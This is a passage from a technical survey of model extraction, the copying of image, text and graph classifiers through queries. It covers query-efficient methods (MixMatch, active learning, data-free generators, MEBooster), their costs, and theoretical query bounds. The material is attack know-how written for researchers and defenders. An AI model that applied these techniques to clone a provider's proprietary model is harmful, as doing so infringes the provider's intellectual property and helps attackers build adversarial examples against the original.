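| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 88.79% | 91.39% | 93.99% | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| SVHN, plain | 79.48% | 89.87% | 94.71% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 96.38% | 97.45% | 97.61% | 0.14 | 0.005 |

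Random guessing among ten classes would match the CIFAR-10 target about 10% of the time, so plain training gained about 44 points of fidelity from its first 250 queries, or 17 points per 100 queries. Between 1,000 and 4,000 queries, it gained 0.45 points per 100, about a fortieth of the early rate.

The disagreements shrink in a more regular way. With plain training on CIFAR-10 they fell from 46.4% of test images to 26.0% and then to 12.6%, and on SVHN from 20.5% to 10.1% and then to 5.3%. Each fourfold increase in queries roughly halved them, which is what happens when disagreement falls with the square root of the number of queries $q$:

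$$1 - F(q) \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{q}}$$

Here $F(q)$ is the fidelity after $q$ queries and $c$ is a constant that depends on the target and the attack. If this trend continued on CIFAR-10, reaching about 97% fidelity would take some 64,000 queries, more than the number of images the attacker had. Three data points are too few to establish a law, but they suggest how many queries the last few percentage points of fidelity can take with plain training.

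On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, training with MixMatch on 250 queries gave higher fidelity than plain training on 4,000. Fidelity then rose very slowly with more queries. On CIFAR-10, each fourfold increase added 2.60 points. On SVHN, the last 3,000 queries added 0.16 points, or about 42 of the 26,032 test images, which could easily come from variation between training runs.

Neither curve has a point at zero queries, although the true labels of both collections are public. An attacker who trained on all the public CIFAR-10 labels and matched the target's accuracy would agree with it on at least 91.5% of test images, even if the two models never made the same mistake. That is slightly more than MixMatch reached with 1,000 queries. The curves apply to an attacker who can get labels only from the target.

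### How unlabelled data stands in for queries

A classifier has to learn which features distinguish the images and which label belongs to each group. An attacker needs the target only for the labels, and can learn a good deal about the features from a large set of unlabelled images. Training on labelled and unlabelled images together is called semi-supervised learning.

MixMatch combines several such techniques. It uses the surrogate's own guesses as provisional labels for images the attacker has not sent to the target, and trains the surrogate on these alongside the target's replies. It also alters each image, for example with a small shift or crop. A slightly shifted photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the attacker gets more training examples without more queries. Finally, it uses regularisation to discourage the surrogate from fitting a few examples too closely.

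For the larger attack on the ImageNet classifier that had trained on a billion Instagram photographs, Jagielski and colleagues used a different technique, called a rotation loss. The surrogate gets a second output layer, whose job is to tell whether an image is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The attacker turns the images, so the right answer is always available for free. For $N$ images, the loss is

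$$L_R = \frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{4} H\big(f_\theta(R_j(x_i)),\, j\big)$$

where $R_j(x_i)$ is image $i$ after rotation $j$, $f_\theta$ is the surrogate's prediction of the rotation, and $H$ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. Training minimises this together with the usual loss on the target's replies.

The attacker queried a tenth of ImageNet, about 130,000 photographs, and used the rest only for the rotation task. The rotation task raised the top-5 fidelity of a 200-layer surrogate from 86.36% to 88.16%, a gain of 1.80 points. Training on the target's replies instead of public labels had added only 1.40 points. For a 50-layer surrogate, the rotation task added 0.55 points, so the benefit also depends on the surrogate.

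An attacker can also save queries by choosing them well, which researchers call active learning. Zhao and colleagues, who copied Clarifai's image filter, chose images by entropy, a measure of how uncertain a set of scores is:

$$\mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

An image that the surrogate scores 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 has an entropy of 0.83, while one it scores 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11. The attacker sends the first image, because the surrogate's answer to the second is unlikely to change. After training the surrogate on the replies, the attacker recalculates the scores and picks the next batch.

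At the start of this method, the surrogate has seen only a few replies and fits them too closely, so its uncertainty may be a poor guide to where the target's boundaries lie. Zhao and colleagues therefore pre-trained the surrogate on all their unlabelled images before the first query. At first, the choice of queries depends mostly on what the surrogate learned from those images, then increasingly on the target's replies. They report that their method raised fidelity by up to 35% over earlier attacks and needed significantly fewer queries. They used it to copy Clarifai's filter with 95.1% fidelity in 1,800 queries.

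Jagielski and colleagues point out that semi-supervised and active learning can be combined, because an attacker can choose the best images to send to the target and still learn from the rest. Both methods need unlabelled images that resemble the target's inputs. The MixMatch attacker had an ideal supply, the target's own training images, so a real attacker should expect lower fidelity from the same number of queries.

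### Attackers without natural data

Jagielski and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that a thief has natural data, because someone who wants to use the stolen model presumably has inputs to run it on. An attacker preparing some other attack may not have any. Since 2021, researchers have developed data-free extraction for such attackers, who create every query artificially. Two well-known methods from that year are DFME and MAZE.

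These attacks use a second network, a generator, that turns random numbers into images. Training adjusts the generator towards images on which the surrogate and the target disagree, and adjusts the surrogate to match the target's replies on them. To improve an image $x$, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement $L$ would change if the pixels changed slightly. An attacker with the target's weights could calculate this directly. Without them, the attacker tries a small step of size $\varepsilon$ in a random direction $u$ and compares the results:

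$$\nabla L(x) \approx \frac{L(x + \varepsilon u) - L(x)}{\varepsilon}\, u$$

Each comparison takes an extra query and gives the slope in only one direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so each estimate is crude and the generator needs a great many.

According to Zhao and colleagues, DFME used 20 million queries to train a CIFAR-10 copy to 88.1% accuracy. The MixMatch copy reached 87.98% with 250 queries. DFME used 80,000 times as many queries, though the targets were different and the MixMatch attacker had ideal images. At Clarifai's price of $1.20 per 1,000 queries, 250 queries cost 30 cents and 20 million cost $24,000.

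Xiao, Hu and colleagues report more recent results for images and text in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (late 2025). They gave DFME and MAZE 50 million queries each against the same CIFAR-10 classifier. DFME reached 91.35% fidelity and MAZE 68.82%.

They also ran ActiveThief, which selects real inputs from public data unrelated to the target's task. Using 50,000 ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR-10's size as queries, its copy reached 83.54%, less than MixMatch achieved with 250 queries on a different CIFAR-10 target. Copying a model takes far fewer queries with real images than with artificial ones, but it still takes many when the images are unrelated to the target's task.

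Text classifiers behaved similarly. With 20 million artificial queries to a model that sorts news articles by topic, DFME reached 83.04% fidelity and MAZE reached 34.83%. ActiveThief reached 68.82% with 200,000 texts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. For a model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, where guessing gives about 50%, DFME reached 92.50%, MAZE 78.72% and ActiveThief 84.80%.

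### Graph networks in 2026

Research on graph neural networks offers unusually complete curves of fidelity against queries. These networks classify items using the items' own features and the links between them. For instance, a network might work out a scientific paper's subject from its words and the papers it cites. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran twelve extraction attacks on ten graphs, three times each, and measured fidelity at five query budgets.

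Each budget is a fraction of the test set, from 0.05 to 1.00, so the number of queries differs from graph to graph. On a graph of computer-science authors, 300 queries falls between the two smallest budgets, so the largest is between 3,000 and 6,000 queries. The table gives the fidelity of six of the attacks on Cora, a graph of 2,708 papers in seven subjects.

| Attack on Cora | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
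|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEA5 | 75.8% | 82.1% | 88.3% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| CEGA | 78.4% | 86.5% | 91.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| DFEA-I | 82.2% | 85.7% | 89.2% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| MEA2 | 57.4% | 68.8% | 82.8% | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| DFEA-II | 79.9% | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.1% | 96.8% |
| AdvMEA | 67.6% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 69.0% | 68.2% |

CEGA chooses well-connected nodes that the surrogate is uncertain about. The DFEA attacks are data-free. AdvMEA adapts its queries, and on this graph its copy did not improve with budgets above the smallest.

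Zhao, Shen and colleagues write in one place that the MEA attacks level off at about half the largest budget, and in another that fidelity levels off by a quarter of that budget. The curves of MEA5 and DFEA-I fit this description reasonably well, since neither improved when the budget doubled from 0.50 to 1.00. But MEA2 gained 5.5 points from the same doubling and DFEA-II gained 3.7, and they ended as the two most faithful copies. On CiteSeer, another citation graph, the doubling raised their fidelity by 7.7 and 3.5 points. Their curves may level off eventually, but these budgets are too small to show where.

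The attacks' ranking also changes with the budget. DFEA-I produced the most faithful copy of the six at the smallest budget and the second least faithful at the largest. Someone who compares attacks at a single budget could therefore misjudge which is the greatest threat at another.

Extra queries don't always help. On a graph of computer products with about 37 links per item on average, DFEA-I averaged 73.7% fidelity at a budget of 0.10 and 55.8% at 1.00. The three runs at the larger budget had a standard deviation of 28 points, so the drop may be due to chance. An attacker could train several copies from the same replies and keep the best, but testing them against the target takes more queries.

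Data-free extraction needed far fewer queries on graphs than on images. Across seven graphs and all five budgets, five of the six MEA attacks averaged between 60% and 84% fidelity with real data, but between 16% and 22% without it. DFEA-I and DFEA-III, which never use real data, averaged about 88% and 90%, the highest of the twelve attacks. Zhao, Shen and colleagues suggest that data-free attacks do well when artificial queries cover the target's classes well. It probably also helped that the targets were small, with 16 units in the hidden layer by default. The need for millions of queries was found on image and text classifiers, so it may not hold for other kinds of model.

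Larger and less regular graphs were harder to copy. On OGBN-Arxiv, with 169,343 papers in 40 subjects, the best attacks reached about 75% to 82% fidelity at a budget of 0.25. The targets classified at most 54.9% of those papers correctly, so the copies must have reproduced many of the targets' mistakes.

### Why the same data doesn't give the same copy

Fidelity can stop short of 100% even when the attacker has all the data the target trained on. Jagielski and colleagues examined this with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They trained two copies on exactly the same replies from the target. If the two copies classify a picture differently, the replies don't fully determine a copy's answer, which also depends on randomness in training.

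The surrogate's weights start at random values, and training processes the examples in small batches, in a random order. Graphics processors add more randomness because they may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding after each step can make the total depend on that order. In double-precision arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. Most differences are far smaller, but they can grow because every training step starts from the weights the previous one produced.

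The researchers fixed the starting weights and the batch order, separately and together, and repeated each setting ten times. They measured agreement on ordinary test images, on adversarial examples they had made using the target, and on uniformly random pixels.

| Inputs | Same starting weights and batch order | Same batch order only | Same starting weights only | Neither the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
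| Test pictures | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Matching only the target's starting weights or only its batch order made no clear difference. With both matched, the only remaining randomness came from the graphics processor, and the copy still agreed with the target on only 93.7% of test pictures. An attacker would not normally know either, so the realistic figure is the 93.4% reached without matching them. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) cites 93.4% as the highest fidelity reached in that experiment and attributes the limit to randomness in the training of both the original and the copy.

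Jagielski and colleagues found that copies matched the original most easily on typical examples of a class. Agreement on unusual inputs depends more on chance, and adversarial examples and random pixels are unusual by construction. For an attacker who wants to build adversarial examples, the 67.1% is therefore a greater concern than the 93.4%.

The 93.4% ceiling applies only to one target, with an accuracy of about 90%, and to plain supervised training. The MixMatch copy of the SVHN classifier reached 97.61%, partly because the SVHN models made fewer errors and so could disagree on fewer inputs. Two models that are each 90% accurate could disagree on up to 20% of inputs, and the Fashion-MNIST models disagreed on 6.6%, a third of that. The SVHN target and its copy could disagree on at most 5.57% and did disagree on 2.39%, which is 43% of the maximum. As a share of the possible disagreement,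 the SVHN copy was less faithful, despite its higher score.

A similar limit appears on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues gave ActiveThief the target's architecture, starting weights, training data and optimiser settings, but the copy still disagreed with the target on about one test image in seventeen (94.25% fidelity). They attribute the gap more to the training objective than to randomness, since a copy trained to do a task can settle on a different solution from the target's.

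### When the attacker has the wrong architecture

Real attackers may not know the target's architecture. Foerster and colleagues report that learning-based attacks can often work without this knowledge, but that earlier work found that having it raises fidelity. They also note that copies trained on data from outside the target's domain do much worse.

Xiao and colleagues tested how the copy's architecture affects fidelity. For Fashion-MNIST, replacing a copy that had the target's design with a different five-layer network reduced fidelity from 58.63% to 51.32% for DFME, from 71.47% to 68.99% for MAZE and from 78.07% to 61.04% for ActiveThief. For CIFAR-10, they used a 24-layer ResNet to copy an 18-layer one, and fidelity did not fall for any of the three attacks. The copy was somewhat deeper but belonged to the same family, so perhaps the attacker only needs to get the general type right.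 *GraphIP-Bench* similarly found that mismatched architectures reduced fidelity for graph networks but did not prevent extraction.

The penalty for a mismatch therefore seems to range from nothing to 17 points, depending on the attack and on how different the networks are. A provider that keeps its architecture secret gains some protection, but these results don't support relying on it.

### Training the copy to match neurons

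Most work on extraction has focused on choosing better queries, but Xiao and colleagues changed how the copy is trained. They describe their aim as learning a model rather than a task, and their method, MEBooster, is designed to make individual neurons in the copy behave like neurons in the target. A neuron in the copy matches one in the target if their outputs over a batch of inputs are almost proportional.

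The idea draws on theory about networks of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs zero on one side of a boundary in the input space. To learn where the boundary lies, the copy needs queries close to it and a neuron of its own that is active on those queries. For the lowest layer, the theory guarantees a match if enough queries meet both conditions and training has nearly converged. More queries help, and so do more neurons in the copy, because each extra neuron makes it more likely that one is active near the boundary.

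MEBooster makes three changes:

- It makes every layer of the copy several times wider than the target's, five times in the main experiments.
- It spends some queries on estimating the target's weights and starts the copy from the estimates instead of random values.
- After the ordinary attack has finished, it trains the copy further on all the replies. Data-free attacks keep generating new queries and train little on the old ones, so this makes better use of replies the attacker already has.

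The weight estimate relies on a result called Stein's lemma. If an input $x$ comes from a standard normal distribution, then for a function $f$ the average of output times input equals the average slope:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,x] = \mathbb{E}[f'(x)]$$

For a single neuron $f(x) = a \max(0, wx)$, the slope is $aw$ for half the inputs and zero for the rest, so the average slope is $aw/2$, a multiple of the weight $w$. The attacker can estimate this average from queries and replies alone. In a larger network, the result mixes the weights of all the first-layer neurons, and the attacker then has to separate them. The estimates were rough. On CIFAR-10 they were only 6% closer to the target's first-layer weights than random values, and on the two text classifiers they were 1% to 2% closer.

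The table gives fidelity before and after adding MEBooster to each attack. DFME and MAZE used the same total number of queries with and without it.

| Target | Queries for DFME and for MAZE | DFME | MAZE | ActiveThief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1 million | 96.69% → 99.60% | 97.57% → 99.33% | 97.99% → 98.71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 million | 58.63% → 94.32% | 71.47% → 96.50% | 78.07% → 86.28% |
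| SVHN | 10 million | 90.14% → 96.01% | 90.32% → 95.19% | 90.23% → 93.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 million | 91.35% → 98.99% | 68.82% → 82.54% | 83.54% → 87.86% |
| News topics | 20 million | 83.04% → 98.52% | 34.83% → 92.93% | 68.82% → 76.12% |
| Film reviews | 20 million | 92.50% → 95.23% | 78.72% → 91.91% | 84.80% → 86.89% |

For DFME and MAZE, these gains required no additional queries. A provider that measures the curve with one training method can therefore underestimate what a later attacker could do with the same number of queries. The ActiveThief comparison doesn't isolate MEBooster's effect as well, because the version with MEBooster also received extra queries for its weight estimates. On CIFAR-10 it received 20,000 on top of 50,000, so some of the 4.3-point gain may come from the extra queries.

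Most of the improvement seems to come from widening the copy, the simplest change. With DFME on CIFAR-10, width alone raised fidelity from 91.35% to 97.92%, better starting weights alone raised it to 91.72%, and the full method reached 98.99%. Xiao and colleagues also checked whether any larger model would do as well. A copy three times as wide reached 97.83%, while an ensemble of three separately trained models reached 92.15%. A deeper copy, a 50-layer ResNet, lowered fidelity to 82.80%. Any attacker can try a wider copy without a theory of neuron matching.

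The gains require more computation. The ordinary DFME attack on CIFAR-10 took about three hours, and the full MEBooster version took 43. Without the final training stage, MEBooster took 14 hours and still reached 98.14%.

On Fashion-MNIST, MEBooster raised MAZE's agreement with the target to 96.50%, above the 93.4% that Jagielski and colleagues found for an attacker with the target's own training data. The comparison is rough because MAZE made 10 million queries and the experiments used different targets, although both targets were about 90% accurate. Still, the higher figure indicates that the apparent ceiling in 2020 was partly a limit of the training method. Xiao and colleagues did not repeat the tests on random pixels, but they made adversarial examples from the Fashion-MNIST copies. MEBooster raised the share of MAZE's examples that also fooled the target from 16.67% to 98.82%, which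 suggests that the copies improved on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones.

The target's weights also affect how easily an attacker can copy it. Some theory suggests that networks with large weights overall, as measured by the norms of their weight matrices, are harder to recover from examples. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained targets with an extra loss term that rewards larger norms in a random selection of layers. On Fashion-MNIST this lowered the target's accuracy by 1.48 points and cut the fidelity of DFME with MEBooster from 94.32% to 29.51%. On CIFAR-10 the fidelity of the same attack fell only from 98.99% to 88.05%, and that of ordinary ActiveThief, which uses real images, hardly changed, from 83.54% to 83.39%. They suspect that the theory mainly concerns artificial training data, which would explain why the defence does less against an attacker with real images.

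## What does learning theory say a number of queries can buy?

Learning theory, the mathematics of how many examples a learner needs, can establish limits that experiments can't, because its proofs cover every attacker of a given kind. An upper bound is a number of queries that is always enough for some method to succeed. A lower bound is a number below which every method fails on at least one possible target. Providers that want to limit extraction need lower bounds, but there are few useful ones.

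### Counting the possible replies

Suppose an attacker knows that the target is one of $M$ candidate models and wants to find out which. If each reply is a label from $K$ classes, $q$ queries can produce at most $K^q$ different sequences of replies. The attacker's conclusion depends only on the replies, so there must be at least as many sequences as candidates:

$$K^q \ge M, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q \ge \frac{\log_2 M}{\log_2 K}$$

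With $K$ classes, a label carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits of information, which is 1 bit for two classes and about 10 for a thousand. Better-chosen queries or more computing power cannot raise this limit. If an attacker stops early, after $q$ queries, and guesses among $M$ equally likely candidates, the guess is right with probability at most $K^q/M$.

Suppose a fraud filter scores each transaction from 1 to 1,024 and blocks every score at or above a secret cutoff. There are 1,024 possible cutoffs and each query gets one of two replies, so an attacker needs at least 10 queries to be sure of finding the cutoff, and 10 are enough. The attacker first sends a transaction that scores 512. If the filter blocks it, the cutoff is 512 or lower, and otherwise it is higher. Each further query halves the remaining range in the same way, leaving one cutoff after the tenth. With only five queries, an attacker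 can identify the cutoff at most about 3% of the time.

Anything the attacker knows beforehand reduces $M$. If a leaked document shows that the cutoff lies between 513 and 640, seven queries will find it. Public data similarly helps an attacker copying an image classifier, because it rules out most of the conceivable classifiers before the first query.

An imperfect copy also takes fewer queries. If all scores are equally common, a copy whose cutoff is off by 10 positions still agrees with the filter on 99% of transactions, and six queries guarantee that. The reduction can be very large for big models. The ImageNet target that Jagielski and colleagues attacked had 193 million weights. Labels for all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs would carry at most one bit for every 15 weights, which is far too little to determine the weights. But a surrogate built without any queries agreed with that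 target on about 94% of photographs by the top-5 measure.

### Random queries against chosen ones

An attacker who sends random transactions learns much more slowly. The cutoff lies between the highest score that has passed and the lowest score that the filter has blocked, so only those two scores are informative. Ten random queries leave about a sixth of the scale, or 170 possible cutoffs, on average. Finding the exact cutoff requires drawing both scores next to it, which takes about 1,500 random queries on average. Reaching 99% fidelity takes roughly 50 random queries and reaching 99.9% takes roughly 500, compared with six and nine for an attacker who chooses the queries.

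The general rule is that random queries close in at a rate of about $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement the attacker will accept:

$$\varepsilon = 1 - \text{fidelity}$$

A short argument explains the rate. A candidate that disagrees with the target on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs has a chance of at least $\varepsilon$ of being exposed by each random query. It therefore survives $q$ queries with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^q$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon q}$. With $M$ candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most $M e^{-\varepsilon q}$. An attacker who picks any surviving candidate therefore reaches fidelity $1-\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

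$$q = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

random queries. This formula asks for 993 queries to reach 99% fidelity on the fraud filter with 95% confidence, about 20 times as many as the average attacker needs, because it has to cover the least convenient set of 1,024 candidates.

Most classes of model contain infinitely many candidates, so theorists replace $\ln M$ with a measure of flexibility, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$. This is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1 because a cutoff can be set to block or pass any single score, but no cutoff blocks a score of 300 and passes a score of 700. A linear classifier, which answers according to the sign of a weighted sum of the features, has a VC dimension equal to the number of features.

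When the surrogate's class contains the target, the attacker can in principle reach any fidelity below 100%. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of queries is of the order of

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for random queries,} \qquad d\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for chosen queries in favourable cases}$$

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses the cutoff as its standard example of the gap. Choosing queries also helps with linear classifiers if the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, such as a normal distribution or a uniform distribution over a box. For a linear classifier with 100 features and 99% fidelity, the formulas give $100/0.01 = 10{,}000$ random queries and $100 \times \log_2 100 \approx 660$ chosen ones. For 99.9% fidelity, they give ten times as many random queries, 100,000, but only about 1,000 chosen ones. Since the formulas omit constants,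 the ratios are more reliable than the totals.

### Extraction as active learning

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, by Varun Chandrasekaran and colleagues, treats extraction as a form of active learning. In most active learning research, the learner picks from a pool of natural examples, because human labellers would struggle with artificial ones. An automated interface answers any query, so the paper compares extraction to query synthesis, in which the learner can invent inputs.

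Any query-synthesis algorithm is also an extraction attack with the same number of queries, since the attacker can run it on the target model. Every improvement in these algorithms is therefore a new threat to model providers. Lower bounds on the number of queries also carry over, but only for attackers who know nothing about the target except its model class. An attacker with relevant data may need fewer queries.

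They tested the idea on linear classifiers that returned only labels. They measured the copy's geometric error, the distance between its list of weights and the target's after scaling both to length 1. For a classifier of handwritten digits with 64 features, 900 queries reduced this error to 0.0001 and cost nine cents at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. The formula $d\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ gives 850 queries, close to the number used in the experiment.

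Geometric error can be converted to fidelity when inputs are spread evenly in all directions, because two linear classifiers then disagree on a share of inputs equal to the angle between their weight vectors divided by $\pi$. An error of 0.0001 corresponds to about 3 disagreements in 100,000 inputs. Real digits are not spread evenly, so the copy's fidelity on them could be higher or lower.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also copied kernel support vector machines, which are classifiers with curved boundaries. In each round, they generated random inputs, queried the target model with the one closest to the surrogate's current boundary, and retrained the surrogate. This took 5 to 224 times fewer queries than an earlier method by Tramèr and colleagues. For decision trees over yes-or-no features, they point to an algorithm whose number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features,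 the size of the tree and $1/\varepsilon$. That guarantee concerns fidelity on inputs drawn uniformly from all combinations of feature values, which may be very different from the inputs the tree receives in use.

### The disagreement coefficient

Halving doesn't always work. Suppose that instead of using a cutoff, the fraud filter blocks one secret score and passes the other 1,023. There are again 1,024 candidates, and the VC dimension is again 1. But a reply of "passed" now rules out only one candidate, so in the worst case the attacker needs 1,023 queries to find the secret score, while the counting bound is still 10.

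The disagreement coefficient, $\theta$, separates the two filters. Take a model $f$ and all the candidates that disagree with it on at most a share $r$ of inputs. Let $\text{DIS}(f, r)$ be the set of inputs on which at least one of those candidates differs from $f$. Then

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{f}\; \sup_{r \ge \varepsilon}\; \frac{\Pr[x \in \text{DIS}(f, r)]}{r}$$

where "sup" means the largest value over all models $f$ in the class and all $r$ of at least $\varepsilon$. The coefficient is small if models that nearly agree differ only in one small region, because the attacker can then concentrate queries there. It ranges from 1 to $1/\varepsilon$.

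Cutoffs within $r$ of the true one differ from it only on scores just above or below the true cutoff. These scores make up a share $2r$ of the scale, so $\theta = 2$. For the filter with one secret score, any two candidates disagree on two of the 1,024 scores, so all candidates are within $r = 2/1024$ of each other. For each score on the scale, some two candidates disagree, so $\theta = 1/r = 512$.

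*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026), a preprint about classifiers that decline to answer some queries, gives a rate in terms of this coefficient, $\theta$, for a server that declines at random. The number of queries is of the order of $d \cdot \theta \cdot \log(1/\varepsilon)$, divided by the share of queries the server answers. If $\theta$ is a small constant, this is close to the favourable rate for chosen queries. If $\theta$ reaches its maximum of $1/\varepsilon$, choosing queries saves almost nothing over sending random ones.

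The coefficient depends on the distribution of inputs. The star number, a counterpart that Ajarra and Basu (2026) describe in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, does not. A set of inputs qualifies if there is a model in the class such that, for each input in the set, another model in the class differs from it on that input and agrees with it on the rest. The star number is the size of the largest such set. It is 2 for cutoffs and 1,023 for the filter with one secret score.

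The filter with one secret score is hard to copy exactly and very easy to copy well. A surrogate that passes every transaction agrees with it on 99.9% of scores without a single query. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) contains a more realistic version of this trade-off. It concerns linear classifiers whose boundary need not pass through the centre of the data, with normally distributed inputs and queries the learner can choose freely. The number of queries is of the order of

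$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{p}, \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\} + d \cdot \text{polylog}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs in the rarer class and "polylog" means a power of the logarithm. The attacker has to find an example of the rare class before locating the boundary, which takes about $1/p$ queries. If $p$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can ignore the rare class and still reach the goal, so this part never exceeds $1/\varepsilon$. For a filter that blocks one input in 200, an attacker aiming for 99% fidelity can skip the search, while one aiming for 99.9% may need about 200 queries to find the first blocked input.

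### When no surrogate in the class matches the target

So far we have assumed that the attacker can, in principle, build an exact copy. A real attacker may be unable to, because the surrogate has the wrong architecture or is too small. Let $\nu$ be the disagreement between the target and the best surrogate in the class. Fidelity then cannot exceed $1 - \nu$, however many queries the attacker makes, and $\varepsilon$ becomes the disagreement beyond $\nu$.

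Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote the rates from earlier work, applying them to servers that deliberately randomise their replies:

$$\frac{\nu + \varepsilon}{\varepsilon^2}\, d \;\text{ for random queries,} \qquad \frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}\, d\,\theta \;\text{ for chosen queries}$$

Both leave out logarithmic factors. The table compares them with the earlier rates for $d = 100$ and $\theta = 1$, the value of $\theta$ most favourable to the attacker.

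| Extra disagreement $\varepsilon$ | Random, exact copy possible | Chosen, exact copy possible | Random, $\nu$ = 5% | Chosen, $\nu$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 660 | 60,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 5,100,000 | 250,000 |

With $\nu$ at 5%, each tenfold gain in precision requires a hundred times as many chosen queries, where it previously required a few hundred more. Choosing queries still helps, but at high precision it reduces the number needed by at most a factor of about $1/\nu$, which is 20 here. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also quote lower bounds that match except for the factor $\theta$. By these bounds, every method needs about this many queries on some distribution of inputs.

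The mismatch also changes how fast disagreement falls as queries increase. Quadrupling the number of random queries should cut the disagreement to a quarter if an exact copy is possible. Otherwise, the extra disagreement eventually falls as the inverse square root of the number of queries, so quadrupling them only halves it. Plain training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN followed the slower pattern. That doesn't show that $\nu$ was large in those experiments, because the formulas describe worst cases and assume a learner with unlimited computing power, neither of which fits ordinary training.

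### Networks that are provably hard to copy

Jagielski and colleagues collected three hardness results for neural networks, and their practical force differs a great deal.

One is a larger version of the filter with a single secret score. Three ReLU neurons can produce a bump, a function that is zero everywhere except in a short interval from $u$ to $v$. With $m$ as the midpoint of the interval, it is

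$$T(x) = \frac{2}{v-u}\Big[\max(0, x-u) - 2\max(0, x-m) + \max(0, x-v)\Big]$$

For an image whose pixels take whole-number values from 0 to 255, setting $u = 99.5$ and $v = 100.5$ gives a function that is 1 when a pixel's value is 100 and 0 otherwise. A network can compute a function like this for each of $k$ pixels, add the results, subtract $k-1$ and replace any negative total with zero. Its output is 1 if all $k$ pixels have their secret values and 0 for every other image.

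If each pixel can take $p$ values, there are $p^k$ such networks, one for each combination of values. Even with raw logits, a query that returns 0 rules out only one of them, so the attacker needs about $p^k$ queries in the worst case. With $p = 256$ and $k = 4$, the network needs only 12 neurons in its first layer, and exact recovery takes $256^4$ queries, or about 4.3 billion. At Google's 2016 price, that would cost $2.1 million.

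But a surrogate that always answers zero needs no queries and, if every image is equally likely, disagrees with this network on only one image in 4.3 billion. The theorem therefore limits exact recovery but places no useful limit on fidelity under that distribution. It matters only to someone who cares about the one combination that the network treats differently, such as a hidden trigger that the developer built in. If every evaluation image contained the trigger, the zero surrogate's fidelity would be 0%.

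Checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, but this result concerns computing time, not queries. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether any subset of a list of numbers adds up to a given total. One network always returns zero. The other takes an input of 0 or 1 for each number in the list, adds up the numbers whose input is 1, and applies a bump function centred on the total. The two networks are equivalent exactly when no subset adds up to the total. For the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14, they are equivalent if the total is 16 but not if it is 17, since 3 + 14 = 17. Four numbers have 16 subsets, but 300 have about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far too many to try. An attacker doesn't have to solve this problem to build a good copy.

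The remaining result does limit fidelity. Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, studied networks with random weights in which each neuron outputs only the sign of its total, +1 or -1. Such a network pulls similar inputs apart. If two inputs have a similarity of $c$, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, their average similarity after one more layer is

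$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(c)$$

Two inputs that match on 95% of their entries have a similarity of 0.9. Applying the formula at each layer reduces this to 0.71 after one layer, 0.51 after two, 0.14 after five and 0.015 after ten. By then the two inputs are almost unrelated inside the network, so its output for one barely helps predict its output for the other.

Das and colleagues turned this into a bound for statistical-query learners, which use only averages over many inputs, each average known to within some tolerance. Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, belongs to this family. A statistical query is thus an estimated average, not a single input and its reply. To beat guessing by a fixed margin on a random two-class network, such a learner needs a number of statistical queries that grows exponentially with the network's depth, unless it can obtain extremely precise averages.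 With only polynomially many statistical queries, its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with depth.

Experiments also tested the prediction, using 10 million examples for each target and surrogates with the same design as the target. The targets had 512 inputs, 50 neurons per layer and between 2 and 20 layers. For shallow targets the surrogates were almost perfect, but as depth increased their scores fell to 0.5, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores stayed high to the greatest depth for targets with sigmoid neurons, which output a smooth value between 0 and 1. Surrogates for these targets scored 0.95 at 11 layers, after which their scores dropped suddenly. Making the surrogates up to twice as wide did not help.

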